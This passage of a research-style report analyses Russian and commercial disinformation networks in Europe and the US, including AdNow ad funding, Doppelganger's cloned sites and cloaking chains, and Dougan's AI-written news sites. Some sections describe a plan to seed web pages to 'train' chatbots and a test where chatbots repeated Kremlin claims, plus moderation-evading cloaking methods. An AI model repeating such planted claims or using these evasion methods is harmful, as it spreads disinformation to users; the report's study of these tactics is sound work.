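Money on this scale could keep small sites going, but it would not buy a television station's editorial line. $10,000 a month would support fewer than ten people at the extra income that three of the Macedonian operators reported. A conspiracy site whose one author uses AI to write the articles needs little more than one such income.

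Part of this money probably came from Romanians, although reporters often describe it as Russian and AdNow's managers may well be Russian. RocketProfit, a company affiliated with AdNow, ran an AI-generated video in which the Romanian doctor Irinel Popescu appeared to endorse a medical product. The Insider reports 445,836 views. Of those viewers, 1,856 clicked through to a sales page, where 843 gave their names, phone numbers and addresses and paid about $30,000 in total, or about $36 each.

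If the sites' share comes from sales like these, the people the sites mislead also fund them, and a state that benefits from the sites need not pay anything. In Manila, by contrast, the embassy had to pay the agency, InfinitUs.

With AI software, an advertiser can fake an endorsement from a recording of a real doctor and no longer needs an actor or a doctor willing to lie. Romania's communications regulator, ANCOM, blocked access to RocketProfit after Snoop wrote about it in 2025. At the end of May 2026, IAB Europe, a trade association for online advertising, revoked AdNow's right to place advertisements through its bidding system. The advertisements kept appearing through undeclared servers, an early sign that a network's income may be hard to cut off.

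### The 2026 investigations

Snoop published its study of AdNow's code in September 2026. Its journalists built software that tracked more than 100,000 advertisements over five months on 1,145 pages of 131 Eastern European websites. That is close to 90 advertisements a page, so the software presumably loaded the same pages many times. It also tracked two other native advertising networks, MGID and AdsKeeper. A notice from CheckFirst, a Finnish company that investigates online manipulation, also titled *The Kremlin's Digital Pirates*, lists CheckFirst, The Insider and the Czech outlet Investigace among the contributors (Nelly P., 2026).

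The study's main finding was that AdNow sent information about Romanian readers to servers in Novosibirsk even when they had refused consent. The team checked RTV's website twice and found that, despite the refusal, information went to 10 companies in February and 17 in May. These were only two checks of one site, and The Insider doesn't say how many of the companies were Russian. Illegal tracking after a refusal is common in online advertising, but sending the data to Russia sets AdNow apart. The investigators also estimated that the network shows 500 million advertisements a month.

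In November CheckFirst and journalists from seven countries published a second study, of the websites that received the money (The Insider, *More than 180 websites spreading disinformation in Europe earned ad revenue*, 2026). From January to October 2026 the researchers collected data on 45,931 advertising transactions and identified more than 180 disinformation sites that earned money through AdNow, AdsKeeper or MGID. They examined 92 of the sites closely and sorted them into at least six networks, aimed mainly at readers in Romania, Ukraine, the Czech Republic, Poland and Armenia.

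The sites imitate real news outlets. Their operators used at least 34 inauthentic Facebook pages to post clickbait headlines with links, as the Vietnamese pages did, and generated much of the content with AI. Among other things, the articles exaggerated Russian military successes and Ukrainian losses, and distorted what Western politicians had said about peace negotiations.

The investigators still concluded that the networks may exist mainly to earn advertising money. That conclusion deserves some weight because they were looking for Russian disinformation. The Journalism Science Alliance grant behind the September study was for a project on "the most sophisticated Russian disinformation campaigns". The conclusion is also plausible, since people in these countries click on stories about a war next door. But the content is evidence against a purely commercial motive. An operator interested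 only in clicks would probably exaggerate Ukrainian successes at least as often for readers in Poland, where sympathy for Ukraine is widespread. The Insider does not report whether any of the six networks did so, which would be a good test of motive.

The researchers also found the 180 sites by looking specifically for disinformation, so the count doesn't show how much of the three companies' business comes from such sites. MGID claims in its company history to have more than 10,000 publisher partners. Even if all 180 sites used MGID, they would be less than 2% of that total.

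Facebook supplies many of the visitors in Romania. DFRLab's *An inauthentic network of Facebook assets links to fringe news outlets* (2026) describes 45 coordinated pages that mix nostalgia and lifestyle posts with sensational headlines, often copied from legitimate news sources, and use shortened links to send readers to fringe sites. The headlines often mention NATO, Russia, President Nicușor Dan, Volodymyr Zelensky and Călin Georgescu. The pages have a combined 17.5 million followers in a country of 19.6 million people, so many of the followers must follow several pages, live abroad or be fake.

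Romanian officials had described much of this system a year earlier. Two days before the presidential election of May 2025, ANCOM announced that it had found a network of cloned websites that copied the government, the health ministry, broadcasters and newspapers. Writing for the Romanian military's press, Luca (2025) explains in *ANCOM confirmă, Federația Rusă se implică în alegerile din România* that false news headlines in the native advertising slots of Romanian clickbait sites served as "trampolines" to the clones. Luca names AdsKeeper, Geozo, AdNow and MGID as the companies that contracted the slots. Doppelganger, a Russian campaign, also specialised in cloned news sites and relied on criminal traffic services to bring in readers.

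Luca connects the advertisements with Facebook pages that usually post sentimental AI-generated pictures. The owners can switch such pages to political messages at election time. This would be the simplest form of conversion, but Luca gives no example of owners ordering such a switch.

### Who owns MGID and AdsKeeper

Reports often describe AdNow, MGID and AdsKeeper together as Russian, but the case for this is much weaker for MGID than for AdNow. In September Snoop and CheckFirst listed all three as companies "with Russian origins". In October *INVESTIGAȚIE Fraude medicale online în interesul Rusiei* ("Online medical fraud in Russia's interest"; Ilie and Stan, 2026), HotNews's summary of a further Snoop investigation, said that Ukrainians officially own MGID and AdsKeeper but that the companies serve Russian interests. In November The Insider described all three as affiliated with Russia.

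MGID has a large Ukrainian operation. The IT Ukraine Association lists a head office in Kyiv and a founding year of 2008. Sergii Denysenko, then its chief executive, said during the war that 550 employees lived in Ukraine. AdExchanger's industry podcast, *The Big Story*, described MGID as buying advertisements, most of them shown to people in Russia, to rebut Russian war propaganda. Denysenko's successor, Ivan Doruda, had left MGID to fight. ExchangeWire reports that he began as a reconnaissance soldier, became a drone operator and rose to lead an unmanned systems group.

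Most of this information comes from the company or from trade publications that depend on the industry, and none of it identifies the shareholders. AdNow could still have a hidden Russian owner, but that owner would have to tolerate advertising against the Russian war effort and a chief executive who fought against the Russian army. Without documents to prove it, this seems unlikely.

A Ukrainian network can still fund pro-Russian sites. If it accepts thousands of publishers with little checking, some will print Russian propaganda, and the network will pay them by the click like everyone else. It could serve Russian interests without having Russian owners or even knowing it. The remedy would be to check publishers more carefully, which is quite different from how a government would respond to a company that Moscow controlled.

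The Insider's reports on the two studies contain no reply from AdNow, MGID or AdsKeeper. MGID's published history mentions a fraud-prevention system that, according to the company, ensures that 96% of the traffic it delivers is real and human. This system protects advertisers from fake traffic but does not help people who see a fake doctor in an ad.

### Ties, payments and orders

AdNow has well-documented personal and technical ties to Russian politics. One is Serebryanskaya's own career. Journalists also found that the campaign of Alexei Besprozvannykh, the internationally sanctioned governor of the Kaliningrad region, had used AdNow's infrastructure. In November they reported signs that the company may have helped prepare material for a candidate in Moscow's 2019 city council election. Old IP-address records connect web resources linked to Serebryanskaya with Fazze's domain, and technical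 links also lead to Neurostart, an agency that works with European bloggers.

Work for a governor's campaign is better evidence than an old job at United Russia, because it means Russian politicians used the company's services recently. But an advertising company that works for a party at home is not necessarily working for the state abroad, and many consultants in democracies work for parties without ever doing so.

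A similar objection applies to RocketProfit's licence from the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, to process personal data. The licence puts the company under the FSB's supervision but doesn't show that the agency gives it tasks. Snoop says only that readers' data can end up in a network accessible to the Russian state. HotNews goes further in its headline, claiming that the Russian government knows the data of Romanians who mostly see advertisements associated with hatred. Because the servers are in Novosibirsk, Russian authorities could probably get the data if they wanted to, but nobody has shown that they have done so.

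All the documented payments went from AdNow to Romanian sites and influencers. The Insider's accounts of the 2026 studies describe no payment from a Russian state body to AdNow, and the network's other activities suggest that it had little need of one. The researchers found advertisements on FL.ru, a Russian freelance marketplace, in which a former head of AdNow's Novosibirsk branch and other employees looked for people to invent names and promotional campaigns for dubious medicines and supplements, and to build websites to sell them. People around the network were apparently selling the products as well as advertising them, which gave them a commercial reason to pay for gullible readers.

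The evidence that AdNow acted on orders is the weakest. Luca reports that there have been extensive investigations into AdNow's operations on behalf of Russian intelligence, but credits Snoop's December 2024 reporting with discovering the Romanian link. In Copenhagen and Vienna, President Dan spoke about Snoop's investigations, and the Financial Times started from the work of Snoop and BG Elves, a Bulgarian group. Several confirmations that appear separate therefore go back to the same journalists. ANCOM ran its own investigation with other state institutions, which it did not name, but published its conclusions without the evidence for them.

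The evidence does not show that AdNow was "hired" for its work in Romania. "Tolerated" is plausible, because a Russian governor's campaign used the company and Moscow benefits from much of what the sites publish. But the definition of "tolerated" also requires that officials knew about the Romanian business, and there is still no evidence that they did. Someone may have hired Fazze, and identifying its client would do more to settle the question than tracing more servers.

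### Călin Georgescu's 2024 campaign

Snoop published its first investigation within days of Georgescu's surprise first-round victory, to explain how a little-known candidate had won. Money from Russian advertising had gone to websites that promoted him. The Insider's November article traces the money to Russian advertising activity and its September article to "similar Russian advertising operations", so it is unclear whether all of it came from AdNow. Neither article reports a payment to Georgescu or his campaign.

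A site may have supported Georgescu for its own reasons while AdNow paid it for clicks on advertisements for herbal remedies. Readers who distrusted doctors and the EU were a good market for those remedies and also likely to vote for Georgescu. The advertising income may have helped such sites survive until 2024 even if nobody had planned his candidacy. Mediapart, a French outlet cited by Luca, reported that Russia had been planning an operation in Romania since 2023 and at first backed another candidate, Diana Șoșoacă, turning to Georgescu only after the Constitutional Court rejected her candidacy. AdNow's payments began in 2016, seven years before the reported planning.

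The best-documented manipulation in Georgescu's favour took place on TikTok and did not require an advertising network. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, counted about 25,000 coordinated accounts. Organisers on Discord and Telegram told participants to add their own emoji or phrase to each video before reposting it, so that TikTok's systems would not treat the copies as identical. They also told participants to praise Georgescu under other candidates' posts. When the Constitutional Court annulled the first round, it referred partly to undeclared sources of campaign funding, particularly on social media.

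Prosecutors have since pointed to a different link between Georgescu and Moscow. SpotMedia's *Călin Georgescu's friend, on his way to Moscow* reports that in September 2025 the general prosecutor, Alex Florența, announced the indictment of Georgescu and 21 others for crimes against the constitutional order. Florența said that Georgescu's ties to Moscow ran through Horațiu Potra, the leader of a mercenary group. According to Romania Insider's *Romania’s general prosecutor points to early connections between Russia and Horațiu Potra* (2025), the two had been in contact since autumn 2021, Georgescu asked Potra in April 2022 to support his presidential bid, and Potra travelled to Moscow in autumn 2023 and again in September 2024. A court has yet to test the prosecutor's accusations.

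The regulator, ANCOM, said that operations like the advertising and cloned sites amplified social, economic and political grievances to divide Romanians and lower their trust in the authorities, and did not aim to promote specific entities. That description fits poorly with a campaign for one man. The payments also continued after the vote was annulled, and Romanian companies were still billing AdNow in 2025. After the electoral authorities barred Georgescu from the repeat election that spring, a donor to his campaign would have had little reason to keep paying, but a seller of miracle cures would have had the same customers as before.

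## Doppelganger, a hired consultancy and the criminal services it used

Doppelganger is the common name for a Russian campaign that has published false articles since 2022, many of them on copies of real news sites such as Der Spiegel's and The Washington Post's. A Moscow consultancy and its partners planned the campaign and produced the articles for the Kremlin, while hosting and traffic companies, some of which also served scammers, brought readers to them. Investigators have the consultancy's own notes of the meetings at which Russian officials gave the orders, whereas nobody has produced such an order in AdNow's case. The consultancy knew who its client was, but many of the hosting and traffic companies may not have known.

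### The Kremlin's instructions

The fullest account is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024), in which an FBI agent asked a court in Pennsylvania to let the government seize 32 domains. According to the agent, Sergei Kiriyenko, the first deputy chief of staff in President Putin's office (the Presidential Administration), directed Social Design Agency (SDA), Structura and ANO Dialog. SDA is a public relations company that specialises in election campaigns, and Structura is a technology company that builds websites and has experience with bots. Both list the lower house of the Russian parliament and the interior ministry among their clients. Ilya Gambashidze founded both, and Nikolai Tupikin ran Structura. The two companies made the cloned news sites, while ANO Dialog, a non-profit created in 2019 under the Presidential Administration's supervision,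 ran invented outlets such as Holyland Herald and 50 States of Lie. The same articles appeared on both kinds of site.

Gambashidze took notes on at least 20 meetings at the Presidential Administration between April 2022 and April 2023. On 16 April 2022, seven weeks after the invasion of Ukraine, Kiriyenko told the group to rely on two mechanisms, "nuclear psychosis" and exaggeration. By July, according to Gambashidze's notes, Kiriyenko was calling the work "an impossible task" and backing out of a plan for five countries, and the group decided to concentrate on Germany. In August 2022 Gambashidze noted that three of the articles sent to Kiriyenko's office had been well received, and in January 2023 he wrote, "They are expecting fake news from us every day." Sofia Zakharova, an official in the Presidential Administration, attended at least 13 of the meetings and, in the agent's view, passed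 Kiriyenko's decisions to the contractors.

The Kremlin had much closer control over Doppelganger than the Chinese embassy in Manila had over InfinitUs. OSW, a Polish think tank, also stresses that Doppelganger's coordinators were in regular contact with the Kremlin, receiving instructions and reporting on progress. In Maurer's terms this is delegation, with a client that reviewed individual articles.

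An affidavit of this kind only has to show probable cause. The notes call Kiriyenko "SVK", and the agent identified him from the initials and the context. After learning of the American sanctions against him, Gambashidze told a relative in the United States that "what they say about me is not completely true". The files became public by more than one route, though they may have a single origin. According to FinChannel, an anonymous source gave SDA documents to German news organisations and told them that the agency had been hacked.

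Newer files support the agent's reading and seem to come from the client's side. Baker and Bengani's *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (2026), written for Bloomberg, describes 73 leaked documents dating from May 2023 to April 2026, including chats in which Zakharova uses the name "Kristin Kiler" and discusses funding and approvals. In July 2024 she tells colleagues that they are still waiting for the go-ahead from SVK. The Gnida Project judges in *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination* that the chats were very likely captured through her account. After the American disclosures, she drafted questions for "Ilya" and "Nikolai", asking why Ilya had taken notes at closed meetings, whether he worked for a foreign intelligence service, and how such a service had got into the company's network so easily. These questions suggest that the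 client had a good deal of power over its contractor.

The evidence about money is thinner. The affidavit's main text gives no fee for SDA's work. It mentions at least 27 invoices for translation, but these were for services SDA bought. Zakharova's chats about funding are better evidence, and together with the Kremlin's control of the work they justify calling SDA "hired".

SDA's turn to foreign influence work can be dated unusually clearly. The company had existed since 2002 and made its living from Russian politics. Less than eight weeks after the April 2022 meeting, someone leased a web address that imitated the Daily Mail's. SDA already worked for the Russian state, so the main change was its audience. The notes even mention using the project for Putin's own election campaign.

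Shekhovtsov (2025), in *The Kremlin's New Contractors*, writes that Western security services increasingly buy satellite images, cybersecurity reports and media analysis from private firms, though they usually act on the information themselves. He finds a similar turn to outside suppliers in Russia since 2014. Besides selling information, SDA proposed the campaigns, ran them and reported on the results.

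### From a fake article to a reader

In the manual for its campaign in Ukraine, SDA asked for articles of 2,000 to 5,000 characters, each with ten comments and three teasers to spread it on social media. Translators then worked on the texts for other countries. An invoice from December 2023 lists a file whose name matches the headline of an article about America's Middle Eastern allies on a fake Washington Post site.

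The fake site copied the newspaper's layout and logo and put the name and photograph of a real Post journalist on the article. Its menus linked to the newspaper's real website, so a suspicious reader who clicked them would see genuine pages. The article appeared only to people who had the full link, and anyone who visited the bare address saw a blank or error page. This hid the article from search engines and casual checks.

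The campaign therefore had to bring in readers from elsewhere. Fake accounts posted the links in comments, posing as, for example, an American from a small town. Gambashidze's notes from January 2023 include a reminder that each story must read as if it went "from a German to a German". The campaign also bought advertisements. France's VIGINUM counted more than 160 Facebook pages that had posted over 600 sponsored items since February 2023. One page aimed at Americans was named CNN California and used a blue version of CNN's logo.

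The campaign began in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and adopted AI gradually. Meta's records later showed that the campaign's advertisements against American politicians included apparently AI-generated images and videos. OpenAI's records led the FBI to five email accounts whose users had bought access to tools such as ChatGPT to write and edit articles and comments. One account holder went by "White Seo". Cookies, the small files websites use to recognise a browser, linked that account to 37 others, most of them named after the campaign's invented outlets.

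Even so, the agency was still receiving translation invoices a year after ChatGPT's release, and it kept a large staff. SDA is a political consultancy that adopted generative AI, so it only partly fits the definition of a commercial AI content operation. The affidavit records a payment of $53.12 for the websites of three invented outlets, including a subscription to the software for running them, so salaries must have cost far more.

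### Staff, methods and Project 2026

*Putin’s “Doppelgängers”* (Lyndell, 2026), an investigation for The Insider, draws on hacked correspondence between the agency and the Presidential Administration. The Administration oversees hundreds of people, including writers in several languages, designers who make deepfakes, and political strategists who use AI to find each country's most sensitive issues. Dekoder's German summary of the investigation, *„Nuklearpsychose erzeugen“* (2026), adds that the European side recruited mainly former diplomats and people from MGIMO, the Moscow university that trains Russia's diplomats.

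Internally, the agency called its fakes "augmented reality". Its instructions explained how to change the meaning of real footage by adding objects, how to stage videos, and how to use deepfakes. One deepfake showed Germany's military attaché at a parade in Moscow. Each fake had an intended audience. A story that refugees in Germany got priority in medical treatment was aimed at everyone with a job, and one that foreign minister Annalena Baerbock had proposed raids on all German mosques was aimed at people of Turkish descent. The staff's work for the Kremlin also included running training camps that prepared people for election interference in Moldova and provocations in Western Europe.

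The newest plans focus on search engines and chatbots. Baker and Bengani describe a proposal called Project 2026 for a network of Wikipedia-style reference sites, media outlets and fake think tanks. A planning document on Germany, dated January 2026, reports 200,000 web pages already created and sets monthly goals of editing 100 articles for search engines and "training" six AI platforms. A proposal for Armenia, written two months before the June 2026 election, called for a clone of Wikipedia whose editors would see which pages drew the most readers and insert Russia-friendly material into them.

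Most of the files carry no SDA logo. European officials and researchers considered them genuine, partly because they resemble the documents disclosed in 2024. Bloomberg found more convincing evidence in historical records of internet addresses, which confirmed that all 42 websites shown in the leaked screenshots had existed, almost all on one Russian internet address that also appears in the documents. Bloomberg also found three Wikipedia-style sites for Armenia, created in January, which their hosting company had recently suspended.

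The idea behind the plan is sound. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested two chatbot models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, on subjects that mainstream media hardly cover. Both repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers. A chatbot that searches the web for an obscure subject finds only the sites that have written about it. The test deliberately chose such subjects, so the rate must be far lower for ordinary questions, and it does not show that SDA's own pages reached any chatbot. A German election is widely covered, so the method would probably work better on minor local controversies or little-known experts. The Kremlin has also tried inventing experts. *Write like a 38-year-old Israeli woman* (Lyndell and Aronov, 2026) reports on fake media and fabricated "expert centers"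 in Israel.

### The agency's own figures

Baker and Bengani write that SDA works like a Western consulting firm, with performance targets, case studies and systems for tracking opinion. A firm that works this way sets its own performance targets, collects the data and writes the report that its next contract depends on, so it has good reason to measure what it is sure it can deliver.

The agency's plans are full of such numbers. One called for 60,000 comments a month in France and Germany, which the agency could post whether or not anybody read them. The 200,000 German pages are similar. At 100 articles a month, editors would need more than 160 years to get through them, so nearly all must be copies or machine output that no one on the staff has looked at.

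The audience targets were optimistic. One proposal called for 200 Twitter accounts, four for each American state, with a combined million followers within a year. Half the accounts were to lie dormant, so the active ones would need 10,000 followers each on average. At the time, SDA described its accounts in its own plans as "perishable" because platforms kept removing them. The Armenian encyclopedia was supposed to have 5,000 visitors a day within three months.

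SDA also promised to change public opinion. Emptywheel's *The Doppelgänger Dossier* (2024), a commentator's guide to the affidavit's exhibits, points to a target of raising American opposition to supporting Ukraine from 41% to 51%. Opinion on the war was moving for many reasons, including what Republican politicians said about it. If the polls had reached 51%, SDA could have claimed credit, and its client would have had no way to check whether the campaign had caused the change.

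SDA also used its exposure in the West as a selling point. An internal document lists 15 reports by foreign governments, companies and newspapers as proof that the West was "seriously concerned by the effectiveness of the project". Among them is a Spiegel article on German officials' discovery of more than 50,000 fake accounts that had posted over a million German tweets in a month. The figure is real, since people outside the agency counted it, but it measures only how much the accounts posted, roughly 20 tweets each. Western investigators can hardly avoid giving the agency such material, but they could help by reporting how few people saw a fake as prominently as how many copies there were.

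Gambashidze told the Presidential Administration that in two years Doppelganger had become the only way to influence the Western public without being labeled Russian propaganda. Dekoder leaves open how much of this was self-promotion. Much of it probably was, because his agency was at the same time collecting articles that called the campaign Russian propaganda.

The agency's best success is also hard to credit to it alone. In late 2023 a false story that associates of President Zelensky had bought yachts reached several Republican politicians, including JD Vance, then a senator, who alluded to it on a podcast. SDA put the reposts in a folder for Russia's Presidential Administration. *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“* (Hock, 2026) shows that the story had run in the Russian newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda and on DC Weekly, a site founded by John Mark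 Dougan of Storm-1516, a Russian operation funded separately by a Moscow think tank. SDA and Storm-1516 could therefore both have claimed credit with their sponsors for reaching the same senators.

The people who received these reports had superiors of their own, and nobody in that chain gains much by passing on bad news. Some reports are said to reach the country's "top official", possibly Putin, according to *Projects 2026*, a translation of one planning file by the Khodorkovsky blog, which is critical of the Kremlin. It seems sensible to accept SDA's figures for accounts and pages when outsiders have confirmed them, treat its audience figures as hopes, and ignore its claims about public opinion. Lyndell, who read the correspondence, concluded that the team has had more failures than successes. In Armenia, Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan won decisively despite the false stories about him.

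### Cloaking and traffic distribution

Facebook and X block the addresses of cloned sites once they know them, so the campaign used cloaking to get readers past the blocks. Cloaking shows moderators a harmless page and the intended audience the real one. When a browser requests a page, the server receives its internet address, which indicates the country and often the type of connection. The browser also sends its type and language and, usually, the link that brought the visitor there. Cloaking software uses these details to choose which page to show. A person at home in Hamburg gets the article, while a moderator in California or a search engine's crawler gets the harmless page.

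A traffic distribution system makes the same check but can send visitors to many different destinations. Legitimate advertising networks use them to see where clicks come from and to send each visitor to a suitable offer. Criminals use them to send one visitor to a fake lottery, another to a dating site and a third to malware.

In *Inside Doppelganger*, an investigation by the German newsroom CORRECTIV, Bernhard, Hock and Thust followed a single link through the whole chain in June 2024, using an analysis by Qurium, a Swedish digital forensics organisation. Hundreds of fake accounts on X were spreading a false Spiegel article which claimed that Germany had frozen pensions to pay for weapons for Ukraine. Their posts linked to one of thousands of meaningless addresses that the campaign used and threw away. That address forwarded the browser to one in a second set, about a tenth as large, which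 forwarded it to one of four addresses. There a program called Keitaro checked where the visitor was, then sent visitors from Germany to the fake Spiegel article and everyone else to a random website.

Platforms see only the first address, which costs almost nothing to replace. The valuable parts are at the far end of the chain, where they attract little attention. Spamhaus, which tracks malicious activity online, told CORRECTIV that phishing gangs protect their servers in the same way.

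All four addresses in the third stage belonged to one customer of Hetzner, a large German hosting company, at its data centre in Finland. Removing that customer would have stopped the campaign, though probably only until its operators moved the four addresses elsewhere.

### VexTrio and the advertising firms around it

Doppelganger's links to crime went beyond similar methods. Krebs on Security (2025), a cybercrime news site, describes a November 2024 Qurium study of Doppelganger's cloaking service and later work by Infoblox. The service also promoted online dating sites and shared much of its infrastructure with VexTrio, which is thought to be the oldest malicious traffic distribution system. Most of the visitors VexTrio handles are victims of phishing, malware and other scams.

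VexTrio gets its visitors partly through an advertising network called LosPollos, whose affiliates place links on websites, often ones they have hacked, and earn a commission when a visitor falls for what the link leads to. The internet company GoDaddy found that nearly 40% of the compromised websites it saw in 2024 sent visitors to VexTrio through these links. A sister service, TacoLoco, tricks people into allowing pop-up notifications by disguising the request as a test that they are human, then sends them repeated fake virus warnings. Qurium attributed both services to Adspro Group, a company registered in the Czech Republic and Russia that used Swiss hosting.

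These firms reacted quickly to exposure. Four days after Qurium's study appeared, LosPollos announced it was suspending its notification business. Two days later, the DollyWay malware, which had sent its victims to VexTrio for years, began sending them to another distributor, Help TDS. Adspro changed its name within a month. Infoblox later linked VexTrio and Help TDS to at least four more distributors.

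The reaction suggests that the firms were connected and had something to hide, but they may only have been hiding the scams. The tie to Doppelganger is shared infrastructure, which could mean that one supplied the other or that both used the same supplier. Giulio Cerutti, who runs the Swiss companies named in LosPollos's and TacoLoco's copyright notices, strongly denies any connection with VexTrio and says that his business loses money to fraudulent partners.

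Infoblox's researchers found long partnerships and a Russian connection among the distributors but "no overt common ownership". Renee Burton, the company's head of threat intelligence, went further, telling Krebs that Russian organised crime controls malicious advertising technology. Even if she is right, that would not show that the Russian state directs these firms, and Krebs does not report that SDA paid any of them or that an official gave them orders.

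### What the suppliers knew

A company can serve a propaganda campaign without knowing it, because each supplier sees only its own customer. Hostinger, a Lithuanian hosting company, rented a server to whoever ran a fake version of the American Jewish newspaper Forward's site. Its records, which the FBI obtained, show an anonymous email address and a payment in cryptocurrency. The money for many of the campaign's domains had passed through the account of a Russian identified only as Konstantin, who exchanges currency between individuals. Konstantin told American investigators in March 2024 that he had no direct contact with the people whose money he moved and did not know where it came from. His denial is self-serving but plausible, because exchangers of this kind make a living by not asking about the source of the money.

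Hetzner told CORRECTIV that the customer in Finland was not under sanctions and that it knew of no link between the customer and anyone who was. Liber Systems, a British company that ran part of the second stage, said through its lawyers that it only rents out virtual servers and takes no part in its customers' business. Apliteni, the Estonian maker of Keitaro, did not answer questions about its role. Keitaro has many ordinary marketing uses, so selling it does not prove wrongdoing.

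Joseph Hofmann's company Aurologic, near Frankfurt, is harder to judge. It carried internet traffic for TNSecurity, the London company that held hundreds of the throwaway addresses. Hofmann said he knew of no customer who supported the campaign. When the reporters gave him the link to the fake Spiegel article, he traced it himself and said, "Oh, that actually leads to us." He still wanted to wait for the authorities, reasoning that a host that drops every suspect customer will eventually have no sales. Spamhaus says Aurologic did not answer dozens of reports of malware and phishing connected with TNSecurity, while Hofmann says he contacted Spamhaus many times. By either account, he had received warnings about crime, but not about propaganda.

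A company's actions after it learns the facts are better evidence than what it knew before. Netshield, another British company that hosted the throwaway addresses, told CORRECTIV that it had deleted some of them, but others stayed online.

The criminal suppliers had even less reason to ask questions. When the campaign's staff logged in to buy domains, they used rented servers or connections that Spur, a cybersecurity firm, had linked to criminals who hijack other people's internet addresses and sell access to them. The FBI agent saw such layers of disguise as typical of state-backed work. This is a weak inference, because any fraudster can buy the same disguise. The documents are much better evidence, as is the fact that most of the logins took place during Moscow office hours.

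### Aeza and the Russian authorities

TNSecurity and several of the other British hosts had links to Aeza, a hosting company in St Petersburg that the United States sanctioned in 2025, a year after CORRECTIV published its work. Arseniy Penzev, then 21, had co-founded Aeza after his previous hosting company collapsed in September 2021. Aeza said it had about 40,000 servers by 2024. It advertised on a Russian hacker forum and rented servers by the hour, which experts regard as a hidden invitation to criminals, who need a machine only briefly.

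The evidence that Aeza served Doppelganger is technical. Some of TNSecurity's data passed through Aeza's network, and entries in internet registers connect Aeza with other hosts in the chain. Qurium called Aeza the centre of Doppelganger's "ecosystem". About a dozen such hosts appeared in London within months in 2023 and 2024, often at the same address, in the names of young people from Russia, Ukraine or Kazakhstan. TNSecurity's registered owner was 18. However, companies like these hide customers from a host as well as hosts from the police, so Aeza may have known the middlemen but not SDA. Aeza did not answer CORRECTIV's detailed questions.

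Bernhard and colleagues doubt that a Russian company could grow so fast without the authorities' blessing. They speculate that officials let Aeza operate in return for the use of its foreign network for propaganda. Penzev's own account supports this idea. He wrote that strangers in Moscow turned up with fast servers after the 2021 collapse and offered to cooperate, and he never explained who they were. But theft could also explain the growth. Former customers doubt Penzev's claim that his first company was hacked and suspect that its owners ran off with their money. If so, that money may have helped pay for the second company.

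CORRECTIV calls Aeza "tolerated" by inference and has no document to prove it. The inference is reasonable, because a host that openly advertised to criminals in Russia's second city would be hard for the police to miss. But the police could have known that Aeza hosted thieves without knowing that it hosted Doppelganger, and they may have ignored it because they were lazy or bribed.

CORRECTIV's and Krebs's reporting does not show that officials directed Aeza or VexTrio, and the campaign did not require it. Gambashidze's staff, or someone working for them, could rent cloaking and servers on the same terms as a seller of fake virus protection. The Kremlin had to manage only SDA and its partners, and the suppliers kept their other fraudster customers when the campaign stopped using them.

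## John Mark Dougan and the AI news sites of Storm-1516

Storm-1516 is Microsoft's name for a Russian operation that has spread invented scandals about Ukrainian and Western politicians since August 2023. Many of these stories ran on websites that look like local American or French newspapers and are filled with AI-generated articles. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), a report by the American threat intelligence company Recorded Future, calls the network CopyCop. John Mark Dougan, a former Florida sheriff's deputy who lives in Moscow, ran the early American sites. Unlike the Social Design Agency, which was an established consultancy with a large staff when the Kremlin directed it at Western readers, Dougan was one man who knew how to run a website and risked prison if he went home.

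### From a police gossip site to DC Weekly

The Washington Post published an investigation of Dougan in October 2024, which the Sun Journal in Maine reprinted. He worked for the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office from 2005 to 2008 and faced 11 internal investigations, which he blames on his reporting a violent sergeant. A police department in Maine then dismissed him over sexual harassment complaints. Back in Florida he set up PBSOTalk, a site where deputies could complain about the sheriff's office, and it soon filled with smears against his former superiors. In 2016 he posted confidential data about thousands of police officers, federal agents and judges. The FBI searched his home, and he fled to Moscow. The next year Florida indicted him on 21 charges of extortion and wiretapping, and Russia gave him asylum.

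None of the investigations reports that PBSOTalk made money. Dougan supported himself in Moscow as an IT consultant, according to *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“* ("Your fight is on the information front"; Bernhard, 2026), the main German report on his hacked files. Before Russia invaded Ukraine, he also travelled to the country and claimed on YouTube that the United States was running bioweapons laboratories there. The claim was false, and Russia used it as one of its pretexts for the war.

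Dougan began working for the Center for Geopolitical Expertise in 2021. The Center is a Moscow institute that the ultranationalist ideologue Alexander Dugin helped found and Valery Korovin runs. It was planning a new foundation, and Dougan was to look after the website and video streams. In March 2021, Korovin described himself and Dougan as "one team". DC Weekly, a site that posed as a Washington news outlet, took its current form in June 2021, according to a PNAS Nexus study of the site by Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025). Dougan had already joined the Center by then.

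### Who paid and who gave the orders

Korovin was looking for a state client well before he started working with Dougan. In June 2019 he wrote to the defence ministry proposing that his Center organise "an internet war against the U.S. on its territory". The Center's link to the state was its deputy director, Yury Khoroshenky, who used the name Khoroshevsky. Two European security officials told the Post that he was a senior officer in Unit 29155, which handles sabotage and political interference for the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. The newspaper also reviewed more than 150 documents obtained by a European intelligence service. They showed payments from Khoroshenky to Dougan's bank account beginning in April 2022.

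In November 2026 hackers published files from Dougan's devices, which CORRECTIV and The Insider had examined in advance. An anonymous person had given CORRECTIV access to a reconstruction of his desktop, with chats, emails, photos and browser data, and said it was incomplete. The reporters checked samples, compared them with other data where they could, and got one person to confirm having sent Dougan an email that appears in the files. These checks fall well short of authenticating the whole collection. But the files and the intelligence service's documents both show the same man paying Dougan in 2022, which is good corroboration unless the service took its documents from the same computers.

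The known payments are small. On 24 August 2022 Khoroshenky announced a transfer and then sent a receipt for 108,000 roubles, less than €2,000 at the time, "for August and the equipment", according to *CORRECTIV* (2026), a review of the story by the German reference site Faktenfackel. Hock reports that Khoroshenky regularly sent proof of payment for running the fake websites in 2022 and 2023. In 2025 Dougan complained of a budget of about $3,000 a month, less than a third of what AdNow paid its Romanian sites. In July 2022 a friend had to send him 70,000 roubles so that his bank balance would satisfy the migration office, according to Lyndell's *Johnny on the spot* (2026), published by The Insider.

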